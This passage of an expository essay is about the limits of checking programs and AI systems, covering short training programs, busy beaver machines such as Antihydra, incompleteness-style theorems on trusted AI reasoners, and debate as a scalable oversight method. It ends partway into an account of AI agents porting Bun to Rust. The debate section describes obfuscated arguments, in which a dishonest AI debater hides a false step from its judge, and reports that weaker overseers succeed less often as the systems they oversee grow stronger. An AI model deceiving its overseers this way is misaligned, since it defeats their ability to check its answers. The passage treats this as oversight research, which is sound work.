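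The 600 lines rely on a large software library, so more code runs than that. But the method itself is short. Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes MicroGPT, which Karpathy published in February 2026. This program trains and runs a tiny model of the same kind, with 4,192 parameters, in about 200 lines that import only three of Python's standard modules.

People who understand a short training program can also improve it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a network to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible, starting from the smallest GPT-2 (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. Each step came with the changed lines and a description. Nobody could make comparable improvements by editing the parameters by hand.

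The 600-line program does not refute Nielsen, since GPT-2 falls far short of human thought. But much of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more data rather than a much more complicated method. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, quotes Karpathy as saying that GPT-3 hardly changed the model, although OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The software behind today's leading models is surely much longer, and METR warns that what matters in training at this small scale probably differs a lot from what matters in networks a thousand times larger. Still, a thousand lines now seems less implausible as the length of a powerful learner's core than it did when Nielsen wrote, though it remains just as implausible as the length of everything such a system has learned.

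### Where the extra length comes from

AlphaZero generates its own practice games from the rules of Go, so its source code determines the result, apart from any random numbers it uses. A language model's training text comes from outside, so regenerating the trained network exactly requires the text as well as the program. Willison describes training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens. Nielsen puts the information in English text at about one bit per letter. At four letters per token, the training text comes to about 40 billion bits, while the parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 4 billion. Describing the network as "this program run on that text" therefore takes about ten times as many bits as listing its parameters, so the shortness of the program gives no useful limit on the network's complexity.

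*Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why a system that knows about the world needs so much information. Byrnes asks where a fact such as "tires are usually black" would go in the source code of a human-level AI system. If programmers write in every such fact, the code becomes long, complicated and hard to understand, because the world is complicated. There are many kinds of tire, not all of them are black, and the black ones don't look black when muddy. If programmers leave the facts out, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might well be short and readable, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and GPT-3 itself is still hard to understand.

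People sometimes use Legg's theorem to explain why language models are so complex. Wyeth (2025) does so in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay he labels as intuitive speculation. He observes that the algorithm that trains a language model is fairly simple, but people mostly care how well the finished model learns from the text they give it. The predictor at that stage is the trained network, which is very complicated, as Legg's theorem would lead us to expect.

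The theorem requires a complicated predictor for a sufficiently general task, but no language model learns every sequence in Cₙ for a large n. The sequences that force a predictor to be long also take too long to compute for any text to contain much of them. Byrnes gives a better explanation, which is that a language model is large because it stores a great deal of information about the world and has to produce each guess quickly instead of searching through billions of programs.

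### Could the long program be readable?

Some people interested in AI safety hope to avoid learned algorithms altogether. They want to write a human-level AI program the way programmers write a sorting routine, out of small components that a person can follow. Nobody would then have to work out what the program had learned to do, and the programmers could choose methods that were easy to analyse. The Cyc project has tried for decades to enter everyday knowledge by hand, and it remains very far from human-level intelligence.

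A more modest hope is that people could understand how the program forms beliefs and chooses actions, even if it learns the beliefs for itself. They would know the format of the beliefs and what the program does with them, without reading a billion of them. A long list of facts need not make such a program harder to understand than Linux with its thousands of drivers, because the conceptual size of each part stays small. But the program would need a learning method that reliably stores what it learns in a readable form. Training a neural network does not do this, so researchers who try to read learned algorithms have to recover the structure afterwards.

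Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that even if it were readable at first, it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is that a file that can't be compressed any further always looks random. This is true, but people might still be able to understand the file. A compressed novel also looks like noise, yet anyone can read it once it is unpacked. The argument holds only if the knowledge has no readable form, or if people cannot find the program that unpacks it.

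He also cites Manuel Blum's theorem that for certain tasks every program can be replaced by a much faster one, so no program is the fastest. According to a comment on the essay, the faster programs contain tables of facts about which computations never stop, and no general method can calculate those facts. Like Legg's predictor with its number h, these programs improve by storing answers that nobody knows how to find, which makes them longer without making their method harder to follow.

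Wyeth's point about safety does not depend on these theorems. He argues that a short starting program offers little protection once it has rewritten itself, and that its goal may be unclear even though it is simple. For example, nanoGPT's code shows that training adjusts the parameters to predict the next token, but not what procedure the parameters carry out after training or how the network will behave on text unlike its training data. Wyeth still thinks a deeper theory of intelligence could make AI safer, because it would help people choose what a system should optimise, which making the program shorter would not.

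## Turing machines of five and six states: short programs that resist checking

The predictors in Legg's theorem have to be long, but even a program of a few dozen bits can be very hard to check. The best examples are small Turing machines.

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Its head is over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of n states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table. The entry gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. If the entry is blank, the machine halts. The table below describes a five-state machine, and 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B".

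| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

This machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. In its first seven steps, it writes four 1s, turns back and erases two of them. It halts after 47,176,870 steps.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps an n-state machine can run on a tape of 0s before halting. The maximum is the busy beaver number S(n), and its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute S(n) for every n. An n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so a program that computed S(n) could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

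The table for an n-state, two-symbol machine has 2n entries. Each is either blank or one of 4n instructions (two symbols, two directions and n states), so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ possible tables. For five states that is 21¹⁰, or about 1.67 × 10¹³, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. For six states it is 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, which takes 56 bits, the size of seven characters of text.

### Settling the five-state case

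Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine above in 1989. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) is 107, predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous.

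Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the obvious method, which is to list all the machines, simulate them, discard those that never halt, and see which of the rest ran longest. The only difficult step is the discarding, because a machine that has run for a billion steps may still halt later.

The collaboration did not need to examine all 16.7 trillion tables, because many machines never use some of their entries. Its search starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry. It then makes a new machine for each way of filling that entry and runs those. If a machine never halts, the search leaves its remaining entries blank. It also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

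Programs called deciders then examined each machine and reported that it halts, that it never halts, or that they could not tell.

| Method | Machines settled |
| --- | --- |
| Short simulation and a search for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets built from repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata | 40 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
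| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The first method settled 97% of the machines. These either halted quickly, returned to an earlier combination of state, tape contents and head position, or repeated the same moves further and further along the tape.

A closed set is a set of configurations that contains the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Suppose a machine's entry for state A and symbol 0 is 1RA. Starting in state A on a tape of 0s, it writes 1s as it moves right. One closed set for this machine contains every configuration in which it is in state A, with any number of 1s immediately to the left of the head and 0s everywhere else. The set includes the start, where there are zero 1s. Each step adds a 1 and leads to another configuration in the set. The head always reads a 0, for which state A has an instruction,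 so the machine runs forever. The seL4 team's invariants work in the same way, but people had to find them, while a decider can search for closed sets in millions of machines.

People had tried for years to settle the 13 machines that needed individual proofs. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program that left 43 machines unsettled, and several of the 13 have names from his list. Skelet #1 enters a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Skelet #17 carries out a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. The proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long, although the machine's table has only ten entries. This is about 700 lines of proof per entry, compared with 22 per line of C for seL4.

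Georgiev's program was 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, which made its results hard to trust. At first, the collaboration required that every decider have a written proof and that an independent contributor reproduce its results. Then a contributor called mxdys put the whole argument into Coq, including the search through 181 million machines, which others had thought would run too slowly in Coq. The proof has about 38,000 lines, and Coq can check it in 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only needs to read the 121 lines that define Turing machines and state the theorem.

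There is now a second version in Lean. According to the July 2026 edition of *TMBR*, the collaboration's monthly log on BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the proofs for all but two machines, and the remaining two were translated by 25 July.

### Antihydra

The same kind of search with six states produces about 33 billion machines. Some of those that halt run for far too long to simulate. In June 2025 mxdys found one that runs for more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below. Later that month mxdys found another whose tower has a height too large to write out in digits.

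The machines that may never halt are a bigger problem. The best known is Antihydra, which mxdys noticed in June 2024. Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what it does, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the proof. From time to time the tape holds a block of a 1s, a single 0 and a block of b 1s, with nothing else on it. Call this configuration (a, b). The machine reaches (0, 4) after 11 steps, and from then on:

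- If b is even, the next such configuration is (a + 2, 3b/2 + 2).
- If b is odd and a is greater than 0, it is (a − 1, (3b + 3)/2).
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

At (0, 4), b is even, so a becomes 2 and b becomes 6 + 2 = 8. Since 8 and 14 are also even, the machine moves to (4, 14) and then (6, 23). Now b is odd, so a falls to 5 and b becomes (69 + 3)/2 = 36. The next four configurations are (7, 56), (9, 86), (11, 131) and (10, 198).

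The two formulas for b become one if we write h for b + 4. Whether h is even or odd, the next value is h plus half of h, rounded down. BusyBeaverWiki turns this into a short Python program, in which c takes the place of a:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        c += 2
    else:
        c -= 1
    h += h // 2
```

The values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. The program stops if, at any point, it has produced more than twice as many odd values as even ones. Nobody knows whether that happens.

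The rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which also treats odd and even numbers differently. The Collatz rule halves an even number, and triples an odd number and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Every starting number that anyone has tried leads to 1, but nobody can prove that all of them do. In both problems the rule is easy to apply, but the long-run pattern of odd and even values is hard to predict. Antihydra seems to be a narrower problem, since it concerns one starting number instead of all of them, but this has not helped so far.

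Pascal Michel had found Collatz-like rules in several record-holding machines. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) argues that anyone who studies more and more machines should expect to meet open problems in mathematics. John Conway had proved in 1972 that no single algorithm can settle every question about a general family of Collatz-like rules, but his result does not rule out an answer to Antihydra's question.

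There is a strong reason to think that Antihydra runs forever. Suppose that odd and even values turn up like heads and tails, so that c goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability. Let x be the chance that c ever gets one below its present value. It may go down at once. Otherwise it goes up by 2, and then has to get one lower three times in succession. So

x = ½ + ½x³

and the solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At the start, Antihydra would therefore have a 62% chance of halting. But people have simulated 2³⁸ applications of the rule, and by then a is above 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. To halt, it would have to get one lower more than 137 billion times, and the chance of that is less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

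The collaboration calls such conclusions "probvious", a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". They are not proofs, because the values of h are fixed, not random. Blanchard and colleagues note that poor models of this kind can assign a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably never halt. A proof would need to control where multiples of powers of 3/2 fall between whole numbers. Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing question about such multiples, is still open.

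In *Why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, Brubaker compares a machine's table to a description of a pocket calculator in terms of its transistors. The rule for a and b is a more useful description, and its conceptual size is very small because a reader only has to keep two numbers in mind. People understand how Antihydra works as well as they understand most programs, but they still can't tell whether it stops.

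### The remaining six-state machines

BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* gives the name "cryptids" to machines like Antihydra, which follow a fairly simple rule but whose halting depends on a hard open problem. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists about twenty cryptids with six states. Most either probably run forever or probably halt, but one has an estimated 40% chance of halting.

Many other six-state machines are still unsettled, but their number has been falling quickly. mxdys's list had 1,214 entries at the end of February 2026, 1,094 at the end of June, 797 at the end of September and 608 on 30 October. An entry can stand for several equivalent machines, and the 30 October list covers 1,303 machines. The September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

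AI models have become much better at this kind of proof. Blanchard and colleagues mention AI systems that proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof of S(4). In February 2026 Tristan Stérin, who founded the collaboration, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of that proof's 260 lemmas without human help beyond the prompt (Stérin 2026, *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*). The original proof had been public since 2024, so it may have been in the model's training data, though 70% of the model's proofs were shorter than the originals.

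The holdouts are a better test because nobody has a proof to copy. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to look for rules like Antihydra's. Their system simulates a machine and compresses each tape into blocks of repeated symbols. A language model then guesses a rule for how the blocks change, tests it on further simulations, drafts a proof and translates the proof into Lean. The system found and proved exact rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed.

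All eleven are still unsettled. The system turned each opaque table into a rule that people can read, as Racheline had done for Antihydra, and each rule led to another open problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They are partly joking, since Radó thought S(4) hopeless and Brady was wrong about S(5), but any proof would have to settle Antihydra.

### Machines that set theory cannot decide

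A Turing machine with 25 states, or about 333 bits, searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. It therefore halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a preprint describing a 120-state machine, with a table of about 2,100 bits, that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If his construction is correct, the 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis also proves that this machine never halts.

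There may be ordinary proofs that settle whether Antihydra and the Goldbach machine halt, but nobody has found them. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory are too weak to settle the question. Consider a machine that goes through every possible proof from those axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever. But a proof from the axioms that it runs forever would also prove that they are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Legg's unprovability theorem also relies on a search through proofs, but here the unprovable statement is about a specific machine that anyone can write down.

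BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces the attempts to make such a machine small. These are some of the records:

| States | Date | Discoverer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
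| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The first machine tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman rather than searching directly for a contradiction. Friedman has not published his proof that the axioms cannot settle the statement. The last three machines have computer-checked proofs that people wrote with the help of AI models. A 7,910-state table takes about 237,000 bits, while a 215-state table takes about 4,200 bits, or some 520 characters of text.

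The smallest number of states for which set theory cannot determine S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson had conjectured that it is at most 20. In the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he said that he should lower his guess, wherever it had been.

Anyone who knows what the 215-state machine searches for can see why it should run forever, and most mathematicians are confident that it does. They could prove it by adding an axiom that set theory is consistent, but they would then have to trust that axiom, and another machine would be undecidable in the stronger system. Matthew House has built a 493-state machine that is undecidable in set theory with a much stronger additional axiom.

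### Choosing programs that are easy to check

The minimal-program argument does not apply here, because anyone can write out a 56-bit program. The bounded-effort argument fits the five-state machines better. Nobody could have analysed 181 million of them by hand, but premise B3 failed when the collaboration wrote deciders that handled nearly all of them. For Antihydra, nobody knows a method that would work, so nobody can estimate how many hours the analysis would take. For the 215-state machine, no amount of work will produce a proof from the standard axioms, if they are consistent.

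A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Being short may even make a program harder to check. A six-state machine has only twelve entries in its table, which leaves no room for separate parts with separate jobs, so a reader can't deal with one part at a time.

But the answer to the busy beaver question depends on the hardest machines, and a single unsettled one is enough to leave S(6) unknown. Most machines in the search are easy to settle, even though nobody designed them. The 1,303 that remain are about one in 25 million.

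Engineers can reject a program they are unable to check and write another. The sorting routine in the first section obviously stops, since each call works on a shorter list. The seL4 team made many of its changes to make the proof easier. Even Antihydra becomes easy to check for halting if somebody adds a line that stops it after a million rounds. The new program is longer and can't be used to settle the mathematical question, but a programmer who needs a program that stops has no reason to want the original.

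This freedom depends on somebody choosing the program with checking in mind. Engineers who train a neural network select its parameters for performance. Unlike the busy beaver question, this doesn't favour the programs that are hardest to check, but it doesn't favour easy ones either.

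## Checking a system as capable as the checker

Antihydra is hard to check because it leads to a hard problem in mathematics. Software that solved problems as well as people do might also be hard to check, because the checkers would have to predict a reasoner as capable as themselves. Two theorems limit such predictions, though both depend heavily on their definitions.

### The Comprehensibility Theorem

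Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist, published the first of them in a logic journal in 2006. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it for AI researchers. Roughly, if an agent A can prove certain facts about when a program S is right or wrong, then A can also prove that S does worse than A on some halting problem. The terms have exact meanings:

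- An agent is any function from numbers to numbers, with questions and attempted proofs written as numbers. It can represent a person, a robot, or a team of people with computers.
- S is a program that takes questions of the form "does program P halt?" Anything it outputs must be a verdict, either "halts" or "does not halt". The verdict may be wrong, and S may run forever without giving one.
- A's proofs must be in a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, proves no false statement of arithmetic, and has some extra axioms about the construction described below.

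The theorem applies if A can do four things:

1. For every program P, prove whether or not S gives a wrong verdict on P.
2. For every P, prove what verdict S gives, whenever the formal system contains such a proof.
3. Prove that S never outputs anything except verdicts.
4. Draw up to three further simple inferences from these facts and the axioms.

The proof uses a program that contains S and does the opposite of what S predicts. In Python it would look like this:

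```
def checkmate():
    if S(checkmate) == "halts":
        while True:
            pass
```

If S's verdict is "halts", `checkmate` loops forever. If the verdict is "does not halt", it stops at once. If S never gives a verdict, `checkmate` never gets past its first line. So S cannot be right about `checkmate`.

But A can settle whether `checkmate` halts, and can prove that S fails to. A can use the first ability to prove whether S gives a wrong verdict on `checkmate`. If S does, A can prove which verdict it gives, and the opposite verdict is correct. If S does not, it must give no verdict, since any verdict would be wrong, and so `checkmate` runs forever.

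Older arguments from Gödel's theorem about minds and machines assumed a reasoner that never contradicts itself. Charlesworth does not need that assumption, because he separates the agent, A, from the formal system. An invalid proof by A is like an illegal move in chess and doesn't affect A's valid proofs. A must be right about S but can be wrong about everything else. S can be wrong in more than 99% of its verdicts.

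Now suppose that S can solve every halting problem that people can. Then people can't validly prove that it can't, so they must lack at least one of the four abilities. The first is the most demanding, although the proof needs it only for `checkmate`. If S ever gave a verdict on `checkmate`, people could see it and know that it was wrong. So S must never give one, but people can't prove that it never will.

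This is much weaker than saying that people cannot verify human-level software. People also lack the first ability for a one-line program that answers "halts" to every question, even though that program has no intelligence. To prove whether it is wrong about Antihydra, somebody would have to prove whether Antihydra halts.

The theorem also compares S with whatever does the checking. If people use a computer to help them, the checker is the people and the computer together. The theorem therefore does not rule out a well-equipped team verifying software that is only as capable as an unaided person.

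The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth concludes that if fully understanding something requires making deductions about a program that accurately simulates it, then no agent can fully understand itself, because the simulation would be as capable as the agent. Charlesworth takes no position on whether understanding does require this.

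### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; presented at the FORC conference in 2026) reaches a related result with simpler definitions. It considers an AI system A that either answers a question or abstains.

- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts A if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate.
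- A is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, A has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a program halts on every input. The routine below, a simplified version of theirs, takes a program P and a record T of a run of A:

```
def godel_program(P, T):
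    if is_certificate(T, P):
        return P(P, T) + 1
    return 0
```

The function `is_certificate` checks step by step that T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always halts.

A person who trusts A can prove that `godel_program` always halts. The check on T always finishes. If T fails the check, the program returns 0. If T passes, A has certified P, and since A is accurate, P halts.

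But an accurate A must abstain from certifying `godel_program`. Suppose A did certify it, with T as the record. Then `godel_program`, given its own code and T, would have to return its own output plus one. No number equals itself plus one, so the program cannot halt on that input, and A's answer was wrong.

The person's only advantage here is the assumption that A is accurate, and the proof fails if that assumption is false. Engineers could build a new version of A that uses this assumption and certifies the program, but the same construction would then produce another program that the new version could not certify. Adding an axiom that set theory is consistent has the same drawback. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this regress. Unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, they do not claim that people reason better than machines in general.

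They also prove a version with a time limit. A program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will halt within N steps, then halts if A answers no and otherwise runs forever. If the program halted within N steps, A's answer would have been wrong. Anyone who trusts A therefore knows that the program does not halt within N steps, but A must abstain unless it runs for almost N steps. If N is 10¹⁸, A would need about 32 years at a billion steps per second to establish what a person can prove in a few lines.

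The problem remains even if the system is allowed some error. Suppose the system always finishes, and any probability it gives only has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. There is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

Both results concern programs built to defeat a particular checker. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system that abstained on those programs could still be right about nearly everything people want to know, but they think general-purpose systems might plausibly encounter questions about themselves. The theorems limit what people can prove, so people could still have very good evidence that a system is almost always right. Unlike Legg's theorem, neither sets a limit on length.

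A proof checker lets people accept an AI system's proof without understanding the system, but most answers don't come with a formal proof. Debate is a proposed method for checking answers that lack one.

### Debate before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every possible destination.

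To estimate how far this could extend a judge's abilities, they replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of the question's length in steps.

| What the judge sees | Questions it can settle | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question q | Those H can answer alone | P |
| One piece of evidence x | Is there an x that H accepts? | NP |
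| A claim x and a reply y | Is there an x that H accepts whatever y is? | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | Is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on? | PSPACE |

A judge can confirm from evidence alone that something exists, such as a colouring that works up to 7,824 in the triples problem. No such evidence is known for the claim that every colouring up to 7,825 fails. In a debate, Alice would claim that no colouring works, and Bob would have to produce one that does. If both play perfectly, Bob's failure shows that Alice is right, and the judge does not have to read the 200-terabyte proof.

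More rounds allow claims about replies to replies. A first move in Go wins only if, for every reply, there is a further move that works, and so on to the end of the game. The tree of all possible games is enormous, but a single game between perfect players shows who wins, and a beginner can count the score.

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. Debate can settle questions in PSPACE because two debaters can repeatedly narrow a dispute about a long computation to one half of it.

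### Forty rounds for a trillion steps

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps but agree on its starting state. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. The first half contains an error if her halfway state is wrong, and the second half does if that state is right but her result is wrong. They repeat the procedure on the half that Bob picked.

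For example, suppose a computation starts with x = 3 and, at each of eight steps, replaces x with the last two digits of x² + 1. The correct sequence is 3, 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, 1, but Alice claims that the last number is 47.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Alice's halfway state | Bob's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | From 3 to 47 in eight steps | 5 (correct) | Second half |
| 2 | From 5 to 47 in four steps | 81 (wrong) | First half |
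| 3 | From 5 to 81 in two steps | 26 (correct) | Second half |

The judge now checks whether 26 leads to 81 in one step. Since 26² + 1 is 677, the next number should be 77, and Alice loses. She could have lied at other points instead, but Bob would still have led the judge to a false step. If she had told the truth throughout, every step Bob could pick would have been correct.

A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps takes 40 rounds, and doubling its length adds only one more. The judge checks a single step, while a person checking every step at one per second would need about 35,000 years. The method works only if each state is short enough to write down and no step involves chance.

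*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of its methods, the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. With 2⁴⁰ gates, the judge reads 43 bits, 40 to identify the gate Bob chose and 3 to check its two inputs and its output. Alice's full list would fill 137 gigabytes, and the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

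### Flaws that neither side can find

In the eight-step example, Bob could redo the computation and find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can tell which part is false.

In their example, a large number x is the product of two secret primes, but Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that x is not prime, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to find a factor, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being infeasible. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice's claim about it is probably true, and she can then divide that range in the same way.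 Arguments like this also came up in experiments without anyone trying to construct them.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then check it all with little more work than it took to write, and point to a false step. An honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the example, Alice would have to list every possible factor of x, which she cannot do. But honest debaters also have to write everything out, so the method does not help when the full justification for a true answer is too long to write.

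The method also allows for judges who disagree. Suppose an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters examine that study, and the first debater wins if about three-quarters of them find a flaw. The number of judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human opinion, not on how long the review is. The number needed could still be far too large, because the protocol's constants, taken literally, require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even when the sensitivity is 1, although a version of the proof in Lean uses different constants.

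*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She is rewarded only to the extent that his estimate is wrong.

With x, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and still be certain that one of them does. Whichever range Alice picks probably has no factor, so Bob is off by 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he is off by only one point in the next round. So Alice gains almost nothing from a flaw if she can't locate it either. The theorem guarantees that Bob can do this in general, without using much more computing power than Alice, if each claim has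 only a few parts. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies would not change the majority. A computation is much less stable, since one wrong step can make the result wrong. For the computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, divided in half 40 times, the theorem's bound on Bob's work is above 2⁸² operations, far more than he would need to check every step. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true.

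According to a version of the paper dated July 2026, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Human and model judges

These theorems assume that the judge can settle the last point correctly, or at least that the debaters can predict how often people will agree. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges are good enough. Irving and colleagues ran a small one in 2018, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

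*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In five experiments with 507 people in total, debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The apparent gain on related topics could easily have been due to chance.

More than 40 experiments with AI models as judges gave mixed results. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. With that many experiments, a few differences of this size could arise by chance, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

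*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate and a game involving code with hidden flaws. In all four, the overseers succeeded less often as the systems they oversaw became stronger. For a given difference in skill, they succeeded most often in debate.

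## Half a million lines of code written by AI agents

In a debate, a person judges between two AI systems. Programmers already use a simpler arrangement, in which some AI agents write code, others review it, and a person reads only part of the result. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he used this arrangement in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, into Rust in 11 days.

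The program is Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory. Bun often crashed or wasted memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust programs release most memory automatically. Sumner is not a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

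### How the agents ported Bun

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the old program's structure, so that his team could still maintain it. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out and wrote down how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents before the translation began.

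After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. In each job, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another made the corrections. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. None of this first draft worked, so the agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then went through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

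The finished change added 1,009,272 lines and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At 50 lines a day, the rate assumed earlier for the program of a mind, one programmer would need more than a career to write even the original half-million lines.

### What checked the code

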